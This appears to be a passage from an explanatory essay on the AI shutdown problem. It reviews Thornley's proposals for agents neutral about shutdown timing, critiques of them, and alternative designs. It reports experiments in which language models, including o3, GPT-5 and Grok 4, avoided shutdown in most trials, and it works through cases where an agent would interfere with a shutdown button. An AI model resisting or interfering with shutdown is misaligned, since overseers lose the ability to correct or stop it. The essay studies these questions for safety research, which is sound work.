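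To add up utilities for different shutdown times, the agent needs an exchange rate between them. Thornley proposes that developers set this rate through training. For a rate of one to one, they would train the agent to be indifferent between receiving an extra dollar only if shutdown comes early and receiving it only if shutdown comes late, when the two are equally likely. In effect, the developers choose the fixed weights that subagents might otherwise have bargained over. The agent can then accept a small loss for one shutdown time in return for a large gain for another, but it still has to ignore how likely each time is.

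This makes the agent more useful but also makes it favour interfering in some of the earlier cases. With equal exchange rates, resisting in the evidence case totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4. The feeble attempt totals 11. In the example with two jobs, interfering totals 13 and leaving the button alone totals 11. Neutrality+ therefore does not protect the button in these cases unless influencing it requires a greater sacrifice or the agent has some other reason to leave it alone.

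### What experiments have measured

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method for reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The method lowers an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Thornley explains that the agent cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to learn to choose at random.

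The tests with reinforcement-learning agents use small grids, where the agent collects coins and can press a button to delay the end of the game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes two scores. The neutrality score measures how evenly the agent chooses among the possible game lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The usefulness score compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible result on both scores.

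Neither score measures whether an agent keeps a plan against temptation or strikes bargains between shutdown times. The training method also hides the agent's past choices of length, but an agent that plans across many tasks would need to remember its plan. A more direct test would give trained agents the two jobs described above and check whether they gave anything up to influence the button, both before and after learning which job they had.

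### Is neutrality worth its cost?

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning it makes agents perform worse. Suppose a game lasts two steps but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button, which gives it time to collect more coins. A standard agent will often learn to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, even if the longer game contains far more coins. Its usefulness score can still be perfect, because it is scored only against what was possible in a game of the same length.

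Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley discusses a similar case in which someone asks you for $10 to protect your car. Refusing saves you $10 whether or not the windshield gets broken, but you should pay because you would rather have an intact windshield than a broken one and the $10. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so by its own standards it makes no mistake when it leaves the button alone. This answers the charge of bad reasoning but not Thorstad's complaint about performance, since a user may want the agent to keep working.

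Thorstad also doubts that we need to accept this drawback. An agent that cares about human preferences can treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. It may also prefer complying with a request to ignoring it, much as his dog would rather eat something disgusting but will drop it when asked.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply, or by explaining the reason for the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the results are weak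 evidence that AI systems would resist a clear and urgent request to prevent a catastrophe.

The evidence does support clearer instructions, but we can infer little from it about a capable agent that understands a request and doesn't care about it. Thornley designed his proposal for that kind of agent. He presents it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent with human preferences and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

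### Accepting shutdown without gaps

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also connect incomplete preferences with shutdown, but in their account it is the human who has the preferential gaps. Someone choosing between options she cannot compare may choose differently on different occasions. A machine that assumes her preferences are complete will then take her for irrational and may be less willing to defer to her. Benavoli et al. therefore want the machine to allow for gaps when it learns her preferences.

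To solve the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The machine compares options first by how well they follow the instruction and considers its task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can outweigh disobedience. Trammelling is no threat, because the machine does not need a preferential gap to accept shutdown. But a machine that applied this priority to probabilities would give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in the chance of obeying. Its developers would also have to specify what counts as obeying.

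An agent with a single ordinary utility function can even accept shutdown, if that function covers its actions as well as their results. For example, we could give a trading agent a utility of 1 for copying the most profitable trader when that trader acts legally, and for making no trade when the trader doesn't. The agent would have complete preferences and no reason to break the law for profit. Similarly, we could give low utility to any interference with a shutdown button. Avoiding dominated plans would not lead such an agent to resist shutdown.

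The theorem that motivates Thornley's proposal does not cover agents of this kind, because it assumes that the agent cares about manipulating the button only for its effects. Thornley expects a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown to be hard to train, since what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work does not. He thinks a lack of preference between lives of different lengths is simpler and therefore easier to train. The two approaches can work together, since even an unreliable aversion would give the agent another reason not to influence the button.
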